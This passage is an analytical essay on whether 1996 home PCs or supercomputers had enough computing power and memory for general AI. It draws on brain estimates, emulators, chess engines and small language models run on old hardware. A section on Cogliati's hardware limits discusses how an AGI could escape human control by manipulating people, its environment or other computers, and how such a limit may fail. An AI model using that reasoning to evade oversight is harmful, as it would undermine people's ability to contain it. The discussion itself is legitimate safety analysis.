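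But this saving is possible only because people know exactly what the calculator does, and because the laptop has a circuit that does the same thing. Nobody can describe what the brain computes as precisely as "multiply these two numbers", and no processor has a circuit for it. An estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s already leaves out most of what happens inside a cell, since it allows only one operation for each signal that reaches a synapse. The estimate therefore already includes some of the saving in the calculator example, and subtracting it again would count it twice.

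Emulators, programs that imitate a game console to run its games on a PC, are a more realistic case because people have built them. In Byrnes's Super Nintendo example, a 3,000 MHz PC struggled to imitate the 3 MHz console perfectly, but 25 MHz PCs could imitate it roughly. The rough emulators often needed corrections for particular games, and the picture was not always identical, but players were clearly playing the same game.

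mGBA's *emulation accuracy* (2017), an article from the makers of an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, explains why perfection is expensive. In a console, the processor and the graphics chip work at the same time. A perfectly timed emulator has to alternate between them. It does part of a processor instruction, stores the unfinished result, draws a pixel and returns to the instruction. All this switching takes a lot of time. A cheaper emulator finishes each instruction before it turns to the graphics, and the result is usually the same.

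The best-known accurate Super Nintendo emulator was slow partly because its programmer kept the code easy to read, so that it could also serve as a record of how the console worked. According to mGBA, an optimised version could be significantly faster and almost as accurate, but nobody had written one. The 3,000 MHz figure therefore overstates the processor speed needed for accurate emulation.

The 25 MHz figure may be too low. Ars Technica's *"Super ZSNES" is a stab at a modern SNES emulator* (2026) reports that ZSNES, a fast but inaccurate emulator from 1997, ran some games at full speed on processors as slow as a 233 MHz Pentium II. By that figure, the perfect emulator needs 13 times the clock speed of the rough one, rather than 120 times, although a modern processor does more in each clock cycle.

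By either figure, the rough emulator needed a PC with a much faster clock than the console's. Clock speed is a crude measure, since the console had separate chips for graphics and sound. Still, the example shows that an inexact copy needs much less computing power than an exact one. It doesn't show that the copy can run on a machine far weaker than the original, as the argument about 1996 requires.

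A method called high-level emulation fits the argument better. A programmer writes new code that has the same visible effect as a component, without imitating the component step by step. According to mGBA, this is practically essential for emulating recent consoles. But the programmer first has to do a great deal of research on the component and the software that runs on it, and early versions are often full of bugs. For a brain, that research would include most of the work of finding out how intelligence works.

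Byrnes's most extreme example is Pong, the arcade game from 1972. A program that simulated every transistor in the machine could not run Pong at full speed on the fastest PC of 2011. Yet a beginner can write a version that runs well on a home computer from the 1980s, because the game is only two paddles, a ball and a score. This version needs so much less computing power because a programmer can learn everything that matters about Pong by playing it for a few minutes.

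### Chess and the bee's brain

In a 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Christiano said that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough for superhuman chess. He was arguing that tasks people find demanding may need surprisingly little computation. A program designed for chess needed very little intelligence, although the game had seemed to take all of a player's. He thought it was "totally conceivable" that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would do far better at them than people. But he said that science clearly makes better use of the human brain than chess does, and that nobody knows how much better.

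Byrnes couldn't find an explanation from Christiano of the insect comparison, so he made a rough check. He thought a network like AlphaZero's could play superhuman chess with fewer than 50 million weights. A honey bee has perhaps a million nerve cells and a billion synapses, at least 20 times as many synapses as the network has weights, so the comparison seemed plausible to him.

AlphaZero is a less convincing example for speed than for size. Its network reuses most of its weights for each of the board's 64 squares, so even with 25 million weights it does more than a billion multiplications to evaluate one position. In its published matches it evaluated about 60,000 positions per second, which comes to about 10^14 operations per second, as much as Byrnes allowed for an entire human brain. Christiano is probably still right that chess needs little computation, because programs that do much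 less work per position also beat the best human players on ordinary PCs.

Byrnes's method of estimating the brain's speed can also be used to compare animals with the computers of 1996. If a bee's synapses carry signals as rarely as a person's and each signal takes one operation, its billion synapses need 10^8 to 10^9 FLOP/s. The home PC's peak was at the low end of that range, so an AGI running on it would have had to do human work with about as much computation as a bee's brain uses. A crow has between one and two billion nerve cells. If computation is proportional to the number of nerve cells, a crow's brain needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, twice the speed of ASCI Red, the best supercomputer of 1996, and more than 10,000 times the speed of the home PC. So even if Christiano's science-minded crow is possible, both machines would have been too slow for it.

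Cannell doubts that board games are a fair guide to general intelligence. A very small program can predict exactly what any move in Go will do to the board, so a network stops improving at the game once it reaches a modest size, and a brain's enormous network is mostly wasted on it. The real world is so much more complicated that larger networks keep predicting it better, with no known limit. If Cannell is right, chess and Go are tasks for which a small program is enough, and success at them on small computers is little evidence that such computers could do science or run a company.

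People have also guessed wrongly in both directions about which tasks are easy for computers. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky recalled that many people were surprised when a computer mastered Go, because they had expected it to require deeper thought than chess. A few years earlier, driving had seemed well suited to machine learning, but the rarest 0.1% of situations turned out to be hard to handle. These mistakes support Christiano's point that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for computers. But they are equally a reason to expect that some ordinary abilities will need more computation than people think.

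### A floor for vision

Byrnes mentions an objection to Yudkowsky's 286: to watch video in real time, a computer has to do at least a few operations on every pixel of every picture. How fast a computer this requires is easy to calculate for a small black-and-white video of 320 by 240 pixels:

- 320 × 240 = 76,800 pixels per picture
- 76,800 × 25 pictures per second = 1.92 million pixels per second

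A 286 running at 12.5 MHz has 6.5 clock ticks for each pixel. It needs seven ticks to fetch a number from memory and add it to another, so it can't do even one such addition per pixel.

Useful vision takes more than that. A simple way to find edges is to combine each pixel with its eight neighbours, using nine multiplications and nine additions. On the 286, this takes about 180 ticks per pixel, or 1.1 seconds per picture. A ball thrown to a robot controlled by this computer would land before the robot had finished processing the second picture.

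The home PC of 1996 does much better. A 133 MHz Pentium has 69 clock ticks for each pixel and, at its peak of one operation per tick, needs 18 of them to find the edges. In practice it would be slower, but it could probably keep up. But finding edges is only the first step in seeing. Moravec's estimate of 10 billion instructions per second for finding objects in a cluttered scene would make this PC about 75 times too slow.

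Programmers can avoid some of this minimum computation. If the 286 examines only one pixel in 16, it can search for edges in about 14 pictures per second. When it finds something interesting, it can examine that area closely and ignore the rest. Engineers used such shortcuts on the slow computers of the 1980s, for example to sort tomatoes. Human vision uses a similar shortcut, since people see fine detail only in a small area at the centre of their gaze.

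An AGI might not need video at all, because most intellectual work can be presented as text. A person reads about four words per second. At that pace, the 286 has about three million clock ticks for each word and the home PC more than 30 million. The pixel argument is therefore strong against a human-equivalent robot controlled by a 286, but weak against an AGI that reads and writes text on a 1996 home PC. Nobody knows how many operations it takes to understand a word, so nobody can do a similar calculation for thinking.

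### How quickly programmers use up old hardware

Cannell uses video games to argue that better programs would not have made old hardware much more capable. Whenever faster hardware came out, programmers such as John Carmack, the main programmer of Doom, learned what it could do within a few years, not decades. Cannell thinks people reached the limits of the old Atari consoles long ago. He doubts that any engineer, however clever, could run Unreal Engine 5, a graphics program for modern games, on a graphics card from around 2000, let alone on an Atari 2600 from 1977.

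Cannell makes a similar argument about brains. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution produced similar brain designs in several distantly related groups of animals. AI researchers then reached much the same solution, neural networks, by a faster search. A method thousands of times more efficient would have to be very different from all of these and very hard to find. Cannell wrote that he had found possible savings of perhaps a few factors of ten, but that AGI would probably need many of them just to become possible.

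His argument is less conclusive than it seems. The programmers of console games knew exactly what they wanted the hardware to do, and thousands competed to do it, but nobody has had an equally clear target for general intelligence. Even some popular emulators were much less efficient than they could have been. mGBA's developer wanted to beat VisualBoyAdvance, an older emulator, in both speed and accuracy, and found large parts of it poorly optimised. Evolution often produced similar brains, but it had to build them from slow, noisy cells that can't copy what they have learned to one another. The similarity is therefore better evidence about what works with cells than about what works on a Pentium.

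Cannell wanted to show that an AI is unlikely to make itself thousands of times more efficient within days or weeks. The claim about 1996 doesn't require such sudden improvement, and Yudkowsky, in his remark about the 1995 home computer, allowed a hundred or a thousand years. Even so, no amount of time will produce a 750,000-fold gain in efficiency if the brain and modern neural networks are both fairly close to the best possible design. A hundredfold or thousandfold gain is much easier to believe, and by Byrnes's ceiling it would have been enough for ASCI Red.

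### Porter and Loosemore

In June 2008, members of a mailing list for AGI researchers argued about whether hardware or understanding was the obstacle. Ed Porter started the discussion with *What Sort of Hardware $33K and $850K Buys Today* (2008), which describes two systems. The cheaper one is a server with 16 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. The more expensive one connects 24 of these servers and has three terabytes of memory.

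Porter compared the larger system with a rat. He estimated that a rat's cortex has 60 million nerve cells with 10,000 synapses each, or 6 × 10^11 synapses. Three terabytes would give each synapse five bytes. If every cell fired once per second, the computer would have to update 6 × 10^11 synapses per second. Porter calculated that it would reach only about 1/200 of that rate if the program had to fetch each synapse from a random place in memory. If the program could store the synapses in order and read them in long runs, the computer might come close to the rat's speed, although he warned that gaps in the wiring could slow it down by a factor of 10 or 100.

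He still thought that such machines would be good for testing ideas and that researchers already understood much of how to build an AGI. Richard Loosemore, another member of the list, replied that people had said exactly this every year since 1970 and that their only justification was a belief that it would work.

Porter answered that he had never been one of those people. In 1969, he recalled, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was claiming that the small computers of the day would surpass human intelligence within several years. Porter spent his last year at Harvard working through a reading list from Minsky and decided in 1970 that the claim was ridiculous. He thought human-level thinking needed deep knowledge from experience, so a machine would have to store many terabytes and read large parts of them several times per second. Even the $850,000 system of 2008 was too slow, since by his most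 optimistic figures it took about eight seconds to read its whole memory once.

Loosemore asked what this conclusion was based on, and whether Porter had ever calculated how many concepts a brain contains, how many experiences a person has in a lifetime, or how quickly people combine small pieces of knowledge into larger ones. He suggested that if Porter hadn't, the terabyte estimate was only a hunch.

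Porter did have a calculation for the rat, but counting synapses gives an upper limit on the hardware needed, as it does for people. It gives no reason to think that an AGI needs five bytes to do the work of each synapse. Another member of the same mailing list had objected to a similar calculation for a mouse. He argued that most of a mouse's brain is used for seeing, hearing and moving its muscles quickly, which an AGI wouldn't have to do. He thought researchers lacked the right algorithms, and that their failure was no evidence that the hardware was too weak.

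Loosemore's question is equally a problem for McCarthy and Yudkowsky, because neither published a calculation to show that a small computer is enough. Loosemore was complaining that nobody understood how to build an AGI on any hardware, and was not himself defending small computers. But the quantities he asked about are a better place to start than the number of synapses, because they concern what a mind has to know, and even an efficient program has to store that knowledge.

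## Whether enough knowledge fits in a 1996 computer's memory

Loosemore asks how much a brain knows. This matters because if a computer has too little storage for what an AGI must know, running it longer won't help. A better program could compress the same facts into less space, but only up to a point.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of the year an institution was founded. If the year lies between about 1500 and 2025, there are roughly 500 possibilities. Recording the right one takes about nine bits, since nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 512 possibilities. No program can store the year in fewer bits unless the year follows from other information it has. A skill can be stored much more compactly than a list of its results. For example, the rules of long multiplication take up a few lines and replace an endless table of products.

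Li found the same difference in language models. He asked them 1,400 factual questions, many about obscure institutions and researchers. Among 100 models with known release dates, the newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size. But on reasoning tests, a model with 7 billion weights from 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023. The result on facts covers only one family of programs, whose makers were not trying to store obscure facts efficiently. Still, better programs in the last few years have brought gains in skill rather than in stored facts.

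### Counting synapses

The largest estimates of the memory an AGI needs come from counting synapses. In a mailing-list message, *The Jaguar Supercomputer*, Mahoney (2009) assumed 10^11 nerve cells and 10^15 connections. A table with an entry for every possible pair of cells would take 10^10 terabytes, nearly all of it zeros. A list of only the existing connections, at four bytes each, would take 4,000 terabytes. Jaguar, the fastest supercomputer of the time, had 299 terabytes of memory and 10,000 terabytes of disk.

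The list saves space but is slow to use because the computer has to jump around in memory. Mahoney calculated that at 50 nanoseconds per jump, one pass through the network would take about 10^8 seconds, or three years. He preferred to divide the work among a million processors, each simulating one cubic millimetre of brain. Cells that close together have so many connections that a full table for each cube wastes much less space, and a processor can read it in order. At one byte per entry, these tables would take up 10,000 terabytes in all, which is more than the list needs.

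Buttazzo (2008), in *Artificial consciousness*, wanted to know when a computer could become self-aware, and assumed that it would need a neural network as complex as the brain. He also started from 10^15 synapses at four bytes each. With some extra space for the state of each cell, he arrived at 5 million gigabytes, or 5,000 terabytes. The memory of a typical PC had been growing tenfold every four years, which he expressed as a formula:

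bytes of memory = 10^((year − 1966) / 4)

By this formula, PCs would have 5,000 terabytes of memory in 2029. The forecast has failed, since the formula gives a million gigabytes for 2026 and ordinary PCs have about 16 to 32. For 1996 it gives 32 megabytes, at least twice what a typical home PC had.

Mahoney and Buttazzo probably both assumed ten times too many synapses. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, assumed 10^14 synapses and 5 bits for the strength of each, and still got about 50 terabytes, more than 80 times the memory of ASCI Red. But they consider this a vast overestimate of what the brain stores, because it assumes every combination of strengths would produce a working brain.

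### Counting what people remember

A second group of estimates is based on what people can be shown to know rather than on synapses. The first, psychologist Thomas Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), put the total at around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the experiments Landauer analysed. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music. Minutes or days later they took true-or-false or multiple-choice tests, in which even a vague memory helps. Landauer often compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, so that lucky or intelligent guesses would not count as memories. He then divided the amount remembered by the time spent learning it. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

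Merkle considered the lifetime total accurate only to within a factor of ten. It also omits some kinds of learning, such as learning to ride a bicycle. Even so, he concluded in 1988 that people could build a device with human abilities "with little more hardware than we now have", if they knew how to organise it. This is close to the claim that computers of 1996 were powerful enough for general intelligence.

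Zheng and Meister allowed for faster learning. They collected measurements of typists, video game players and memory champions, and found that people take in or act on about 10 bits per second. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, which is about 18 bits per second. Someone who learned at 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The genome could add at most 0.8 gigabytes, so the total is about 5 gigabytes.

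One objection is that the brain may learn unconsciously from the senses, which deliver about a billion bits per second. In reply, Zheng and Meister point to an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted, but learning that most edges are within 20 degrees of vertical takes only about two bits. This reply is convincing for simple visual regularities, but less so for faces, voices or a tennis player's movements, which nobody can describe in a few bits.

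Knowledge of a language takes up little space. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, assumed that an adult knows 40,000 English words and idioms. They allowed 10 bits for the sound of each and 300 bits for its meaning. Grammar added only about 700 bits. Their upper estimate for the whole language was about 5 megabytes, which would still fit in a home PC's memory. But the 300 bits only locate a meaning among other meanings, so they might distinguish an accordion from a piano but don't include how an accordion works.

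Byrnes based his estimate of 10 gigabytes on GPT-3. He guessed that the model would compress to 100 gigabytes and contained 100 times as much as any person knows about things like vocabulary, celebrities and insects, so one person's knowledge of such things would take about one gigabyte. He multiplied by ten because he thought this kind of knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex. A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that this assumes a language model of 2022 already stores everything human-level language requires, which is the hardest part of the question.

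Another reader persuaded Byrnes to raise the figure by pointing to Kim Peek, an American savant who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes thought the books might compress to 3 gigabytes. But Peek also memorised telephone books, which are harder to compress, so Byrnes felt more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes.

The stories about Peek are hard to reconcile with the laboratory measurements. Three gigabytes is 2.4 × 10^10 bits, which would take 76 years to learn at 10 bits per second without sleep, and Peek died at 58. Either he remembered less than people reported, or a few people learn much faster than the experiments suggest. An AGI could also store the text of books on disk rather than in memory. The reader who brought up Peek noted that he made few connections between the things he had read, so his memory is poor evidence of how much storage intelligence needs.

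### Room to learn

These low estimates measure what a person has already learned, but learning it may take much more memory than storing it. For example, a network with 10^11 weights that has trained on a single word has learned almost nothing, despite its enormous capacity. Byrnes later admitted that he had been careless about this distinction.

Byrnes suggests that a learner needs spare capacity to track ideas that will mostly turn out to be false. A child who hears a new word may have dozens of guesses about its meaning, and each later use of the word makes some of them more likely and others less. Once the child knows the meaning, the other guesses are useless. Byrnes thinks this explains why AI researchers get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

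Landauer speculated in 1986 that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than those facts require. He made the same distinction in the title of his 1988 reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

The low estimates may be enough for a finished program that only applies what it knows. An AGI that keeps learning, as Voss's definition requires, needs more, but nobody has measured how much more. Ten times Landauer's figure would be 1.25 gigabytes, about the capacity of a home PC's disk in 1996. A thousand times his figure would be 125 gigabytes, which only a supercomputer had then.

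Byrnes agrees that an AGI must keep learning, but he guesses that tracking all these unlikely ideas involves less than 1% of the brain's signals. The rest of the time, a program could use a much smaller store of what it actually believes. Limited fast memory would then be less of a problem, but the program would still have to keep the larger store somewhere.

### Knowledge in a neural network

Neural networks need several times as much space for facts as a compressed file does. Researchers measure how much a network can store by using made-up biographies, as *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) explains. A program picks each person's details at random, so they can't be guessed, and they contain about 47.6 bits of information per person. The researchers train a network on the biographies, work out how many bits it has learned, and divide by the number of weights.

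*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that a network can store at most two bits of knowledge per weight, even when each weight takes up only one byte. Storing facts about a million imaginary people would therefore take about 24 million weights, or 24 megabytes, compared with 6 megabytes for a perfectly compressed file. Li cites another measurement of about 3.6 bits per weight, which would reduce the network to 13 megabytes.

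The table shows the smallest store of 1996 that could hold each estimated amount of human knowledge, at the lower rate of two bits per one-byte weight. The stores are the home PC's memory (16 megabytes) and disk (1 to 2 gigabytes), and ASCI Red's memory (600 gigabytes) and disk (about a terabyte).

| Estimate | Compressed file | Smallest store for the file | Neural network | Smallest store for the network |
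|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mollica and Piantadosi, English only | 1.5 MB | home PC's memory | 6 MB | home PC's memory |
| Landauer | 125 MB | home PC's disk | 500 MB | home PC's disk |
| Zheng and Meister, learning and genome | 5 GB | ASCI Red's memory | 20 GB | ASCI Red's memory |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 GB | ASCI Red's memory | 40 GB | ASCI Red's memory |
| Byrnes, 2024 | 100 GB | ASCI Red's memory | 400 GB | ASCI Red's memory |
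| Zheng and Meister, synapses | – | – | 50 TB | none |
| Mahoney, synapses | – | – | 4,000 TB | none |
| Buttazzo, synapses | – | – | 5,000 TB | none |

So ASCI Red could hold the amount of information in every estimate based on what people know, but every estimate based on synapses exceeded its capacity. The home PC could hold the amount Landauer estimated, but only on its disk.

Storing knowledge from books is not the main difficulty. *Physics of Language Models* calculates that a network with 7 billion weights can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. At one byte per weight, the network would take up 7 gigabytes, enough to fill the disks of four to seven home PCs. Much smaller networks can hold a useful number of facts. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), a network with 55 million weights memorised a million facts with 80%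 accuracy, and one with 160 million weights memorised seven million. Even the smaller network would not fit in the home PC's memory.

Small language models have also become much more capable. Some 7-billion-weight models of 2026 match much larger predecessors on tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. At four bits per weight, such a model takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which is too much for a 1996 home PC's disk but a small part of ASCI Red's memory. A model with a billion weights, such as Google's Gemma 3 1B, takes up less than a gigabyte and would fit on the PC's disk. It can hold a simple conversation, but it is far from an AGI.

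The home PC's 16 megabytes can hold only 32 million four-bit weights, less than a two-hundredth of the larger model's 7 billion. Li cites a trend in which capability per weight doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate a 16-megabyte network would match the larger model in a little over two years, but the trend almost certainly won't continue that far, because exams also test facts, and Li's own results suggest that facts don't compress.

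### Sixteen megabytes and a disk

Byrnes also used memory as an argument against Yudkowsky's 286. The processor can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and not even a superintelligence could fit more information than that into it. Byrnes had a hunch that the world is too complicated for a program to do human work with so little knowledge. He also thought a 286 would be too slow to make up for the missing knowledge by working things out as needed.

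A Pentium could address up to 4 gigabytes, but memory was expensive. The typical home PC of 1996 had no more memory than a 286 could address, so the objection applies to it as well.

Knowledge that doesn't fit in memory can stay on disk until the program needs it. A disk in 1996 took about 15 milliseconds to reach a random location, so a program could look up about 65 facts per second. A program reading at a human pace of four words per second could therefore look up about 16 facts per word, which might be plenty if it can select the right facts.

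An ordinary neural network can't work this way, because it uses nearly all its weights for every word. If a computer had to read the 500-megabyte network in Landauer's row from disk at 4 megabytes per second, each word would take about two minutes, and a 1,000-word letter would take 35 hours. Cannell gives the example of networks that store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but the computer has to use all the weights to find out what is at a single point. A tree-shaped index finds the point in a few steps but takes up much more space. The home PC was short of both speed and space, so neither method suited it well.

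The computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's post suggested that an AGI could consist of many specialised networks and load only the ones it needs for its current task. An 8-megabyte network would take two seconds to load from the home PC's disk, which is a tolerable delay when the program switches from arithmetic to cooking. But an AGI would also have to be good at problems that draw on many subjects at once, and these would keep the disk busy most of the time.

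Working things out on demand saves space only for knowledge that can be derived from other knowledge. A program can recalculate a table of square roots, but it can't calculate when a particular Chinese hacking contest began (one of Li's examples). An AGI could do without most facts of that kind, or look them up on a CD-ROM, as people use an encyclopedia. In fast memory, it mainly needs the skill to find and use them. Recent language models have compressed skill well, so 16 megabytes is not obviously too little, though nobody has shown that it is enough.

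### Cogliati's limits

Joshua Cogliati has tried to determine how small a computer must be to guarantee that it can't run a dangerous AGI. He was inspired by the rules that keep stores of uranium too small to start a chain reaction. His *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans* summarises the results of a 2025 paper. In his view, 64 kilobytes of total storage is definitely too little for an AGI that could become independent of people, and 2 megabytes is very likely too little. The total includes any disk the computer controls, which he treats as slow memory.

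An earlier draft of the argument, *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, lists three ways an AGI could escape: by manipulating people, the physical environment or other computers. Cogliati assumes that manipulating people requires fluent language and that manipulating the environment requires simulating it. He considers a computer safe if it is too small to do either. But computer viruses have spread to other machines for decades without either ability, as he acknowledges, so the argument doesn't rule out escape by manipulating other computers.

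His argument about language relies on vocabulary size. A list of 10,000 common words takes up 75,880 bytes, more than a Commodore 64's whole memory. Language programs usually represent each word as a list of at least 100 numbers. At one byte per number, 512 kilobytes would hold only about 5,000 words.

Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate shows how much the memory needed depends on the method of storage. At 10 bits per word, the sounds of 20,000 words take up only 25 kilobytes, which would fit in a Commodore 64. Adding 300 bits for each word's meaning raises the total to about 775 kilobytes, too much for that machine. But their lowest estimate for a complete knowledge of English is about 100 kilobytes, so their work doesn't rule out 512 kilobytes. The 2-megabyte limit is open to a similar objection, because their best guess of 1.5 megabytes would fit and leave about half a megabyte for everything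 else.

The argument about simulation is even weaker. Cogliati correctly calculates that a model of a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 atoms, at 72 bytes per atom, would not fit in 64 kilobytes, but people build bridges and cook dinner without simulating atoms.

For a computer about as powerful as a home PC of 1996, he relies on experience instead. He thinks people probably wouldn't create an AGI by accident on a Cray-1, which had 8 megabytes of memory. Such machines had existed for almost half a century, and desktop computers had matched them since the late 1990s, yet nobody had made an AGI. He adds that a fruit fly has about 50 million synapses, and evolution has not produced general intelligence in a brain that size. Both observations are evidence that an AGI program for such a computer would be hard to find, but they don't show that it can't exist.

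In a comment on Byrnes's post, Cogliati wrote that it would be very hard to prove that a home computer from 1995 could not become a "seed AGI", an AGI that starts small and obtains better hardware for itself. He pointed out that such a computer could hold the 1.3 million base pairs of a simple bacterium's DNA and a rough model of every atom in the bacterium's largest protein, so he thought it might be able to design new biological machinery. However, storing a genome is far easier than designing one, and this genome takes up only about 330 kilobytes.

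His upper limit is what a simulation of the whole brain would need, which he puts at about 10^18 FLOP/s and a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of storage. That much storage is about 500 million times his lower limit of 2 megabytes, and both the home PC, with its disk, and ASCI Red fall between the two. In a comment under *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, published in May 2026, he described the true minimum as an unknown physical constant that people may never be able to determine.

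## Tests of modern programs on 1990s hardware

Nobody can yet test an AGI on a Pentium, but people have run other modern programs on computers of the 1990s, or at the speed of such computers. If a modern program does far better on an old machine than 1990s programs did, the machine was capable of more than those programs showed. The second claim is that computers of 1996 were likewise capable of general intelligence, given the right program.

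### Chess

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 ordinary 120 MHz processors and 480 chips built only for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke, a pseudonymous contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, asked how small a computer could have won with a modern program. Hippke tested Stockfish 8, a program from 2016 that uses no neural network.

A chess program chooses its move by examining positions that could arise later in the game, and a slower computer examines fewer of them in the same time. So hippke simulated an old PC by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine. He had it play about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs with known Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% against them.

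Stockfish's rating fell to about 2,850, the same as Kasparov's, when it ran at the equivalent of 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486, an Intel processor from 1994, runs about 70 million per second. By Moravec's figure for its chips, Deep Blue was more than 40,000 times as fast as the 486.

In July 2021 hippke repeated the test more carefully for *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He started with a version rated 3,302 that examined 17.5 million positions per move, then halved that number twelve times and played each version against the one before. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points and the last by 335, so even a very good program plays badly on a very slow computer. He also looked up measured speeds for Stockfish on old PCs, which are a better guide than a general rating of the processor. This moved the estimated year in which a home PC could have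 matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Actual PC programs reached that level in about 2006, so the hardware overhang in chess lasted roughly ten years.

hippke's figures seem to allow an earlier year than 1997. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 positions per second. In 22.5 seconds, the average time per move in his baseline version, it would examine about 140,000 positions, enough for a rating of nearly 3,000 in his results. Kasparov and Deep Blue had about three minutes per move. hippke warned that the speeds he matched to each year could be wrong by a factor of a few, but a home PC of 1996 was probably fast enough.

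In a comment under *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke said he had given Stockfish one gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. He later found that the amount of memory changes the rating by only a few points. The test involved no games against people.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) ran Rebel 6, a leading chess program of the mid-1990s, on a modern server. Rebel drew 18 of its 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and lost the rest. About 200 times as much computing had raised its rating by only 274 points, from 2,415 to 2,689. That is 23% of the rating gap between Rebel on a 1994 PC and Stockfish on a 2020 PC, so the better program accounts for the other 77%. Rebel had to examine 800 times as many positions as Stockfish 13 to play as well.

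If a program needed 800 times less processing power than Moravec estimated for the brain, ASCI Red would have been more than fast enough, since it fell short of his estimate by a factor of 100. The home PC would still have been over 900 times too slow. But an 800-fold reduction may be too optimistic, because hippke measured how much a new program improves on an old one. Nobody knows whether a program can improve on the brain by as much, since the brain may already be closer in efficiency to Stockfish than to Rebel.

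Chess programs are also unusually easy to improve. The rules are exact, and Stockfish's developers can test each change by having the program play thousands of short games. Even so, hippke guessed that better programs would never reduce the computing needed by more than a factor of 1,000 on very slow machines. Programs based on neural networks did somewhat worse at low speeds. He estimated that Leela Chess Zero, which is one such program, would reach a rating of about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needed half as much computing to play that well.

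### Reading handwritten digits

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied modern methods to a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network has only 9,760 weights. LeCun's team trained it with 7,291 small images for three days on a Sun workstation, and it misread 5% of the test digits.

Karpathy's copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop. He believed the original images were lost, so he shrank similar ones to the same size, and his copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits compared with the original's 102. He then changed the methods one by one:

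| Version | Mistakes | Training time at 1989 speed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | 82 | 3 days |
| New error measure and learning rule | 72 | 3 days |
| Further modern methods added | 32 | almost 12 days |
| Original methods, 50,000 images | 54 | about 3 months |
| All modern methods, 50,000 images | 24 | about 10 weeks |

The last two durations follow from the number of images and the number of times the network sees each one, assuming 80 times in the final case.

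With the same images and the same amount of training, modern methods removed only 12% of the mistakes. Two main additions produced a larger gain, reducing the total to 32 mistakes. Karpathy shifted the images by up to one pixel to give the network more varied examples, and he switched off a random quarter of the signals into one layer during training so that the network could not rely too heavily on any one signal. These methods worked only with nearly four times as much training. Training the original version longer without them did not help.

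None of this made the finished network slower. It does about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions per digit, so a home PC of 1996 could have read up to 1,000 digits per second with any of the five versions. In this small case, later methods would have produced a better program for the same computer, reducing mistakes from 82 to 24, though part of that improvement needed seven times as many images. Karpathy also tried a very small version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it did worse than LeCun's design. He concluded that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

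### Language models on old PCs

Karpathy also wrote llama2.c, a short program that runs language models of the same design as Meta's Llama 2. To test it, he trained several small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that larger language models had written. Hobbyists have since adapted the program to run on many old computers.

The best-known attempt is EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98*, from December 2024. EXO Labs, which makes software for running AI on everyday devices, bought a used PC with 128 megabytes of memory for £118.88. The machine was considerably faster than a home PC of 1996, with a Pentium II processor that ran at 350 MHz according to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system*. EXO Labs estimated the speed of the largest model, Llama 3.2 1B, by running a part of it that fitted in memory and combining the result with measurements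 of the disk's read speed.

Yeo (2025), a retrocomputing enthusiast, ported llama2.c to DOS, the operating system that PCs used before Windows. He tested it on a 486 and on a 200 MHz Pentium MMX laptop that he dates to 1996, although Intel did not release that type of Pentium until January 1997. An AI system wrote all of *vellm*, another DOS version, which its developer ran on an 83 MHz Pentium. SupraLabs, which makes small language models, reports that a user ran its chat model on a 1,000 MHz Athlon from around 2000.

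| Processor | Weights | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz | 260,000 | 2.08 | Yeo |
| Pentium, 83 MHz | 15 million | 0.27 | *vellm* |
| Pentium, 83 MHz | 42 million | 0.11 | *vellm* |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz | 260,000 | 15.32 | Yeo |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz | 15 million | 0.43 | Yeo |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz | 260,000 | 39.31 | EXO Labs |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz | 15 million | 1.03 | EXO Labs |
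| Pentium II, 350 MHz | 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimated) | EXO Labs |
| Athlon, 1,000 MHz | 50 million | about 1.3 | SupraLabs |

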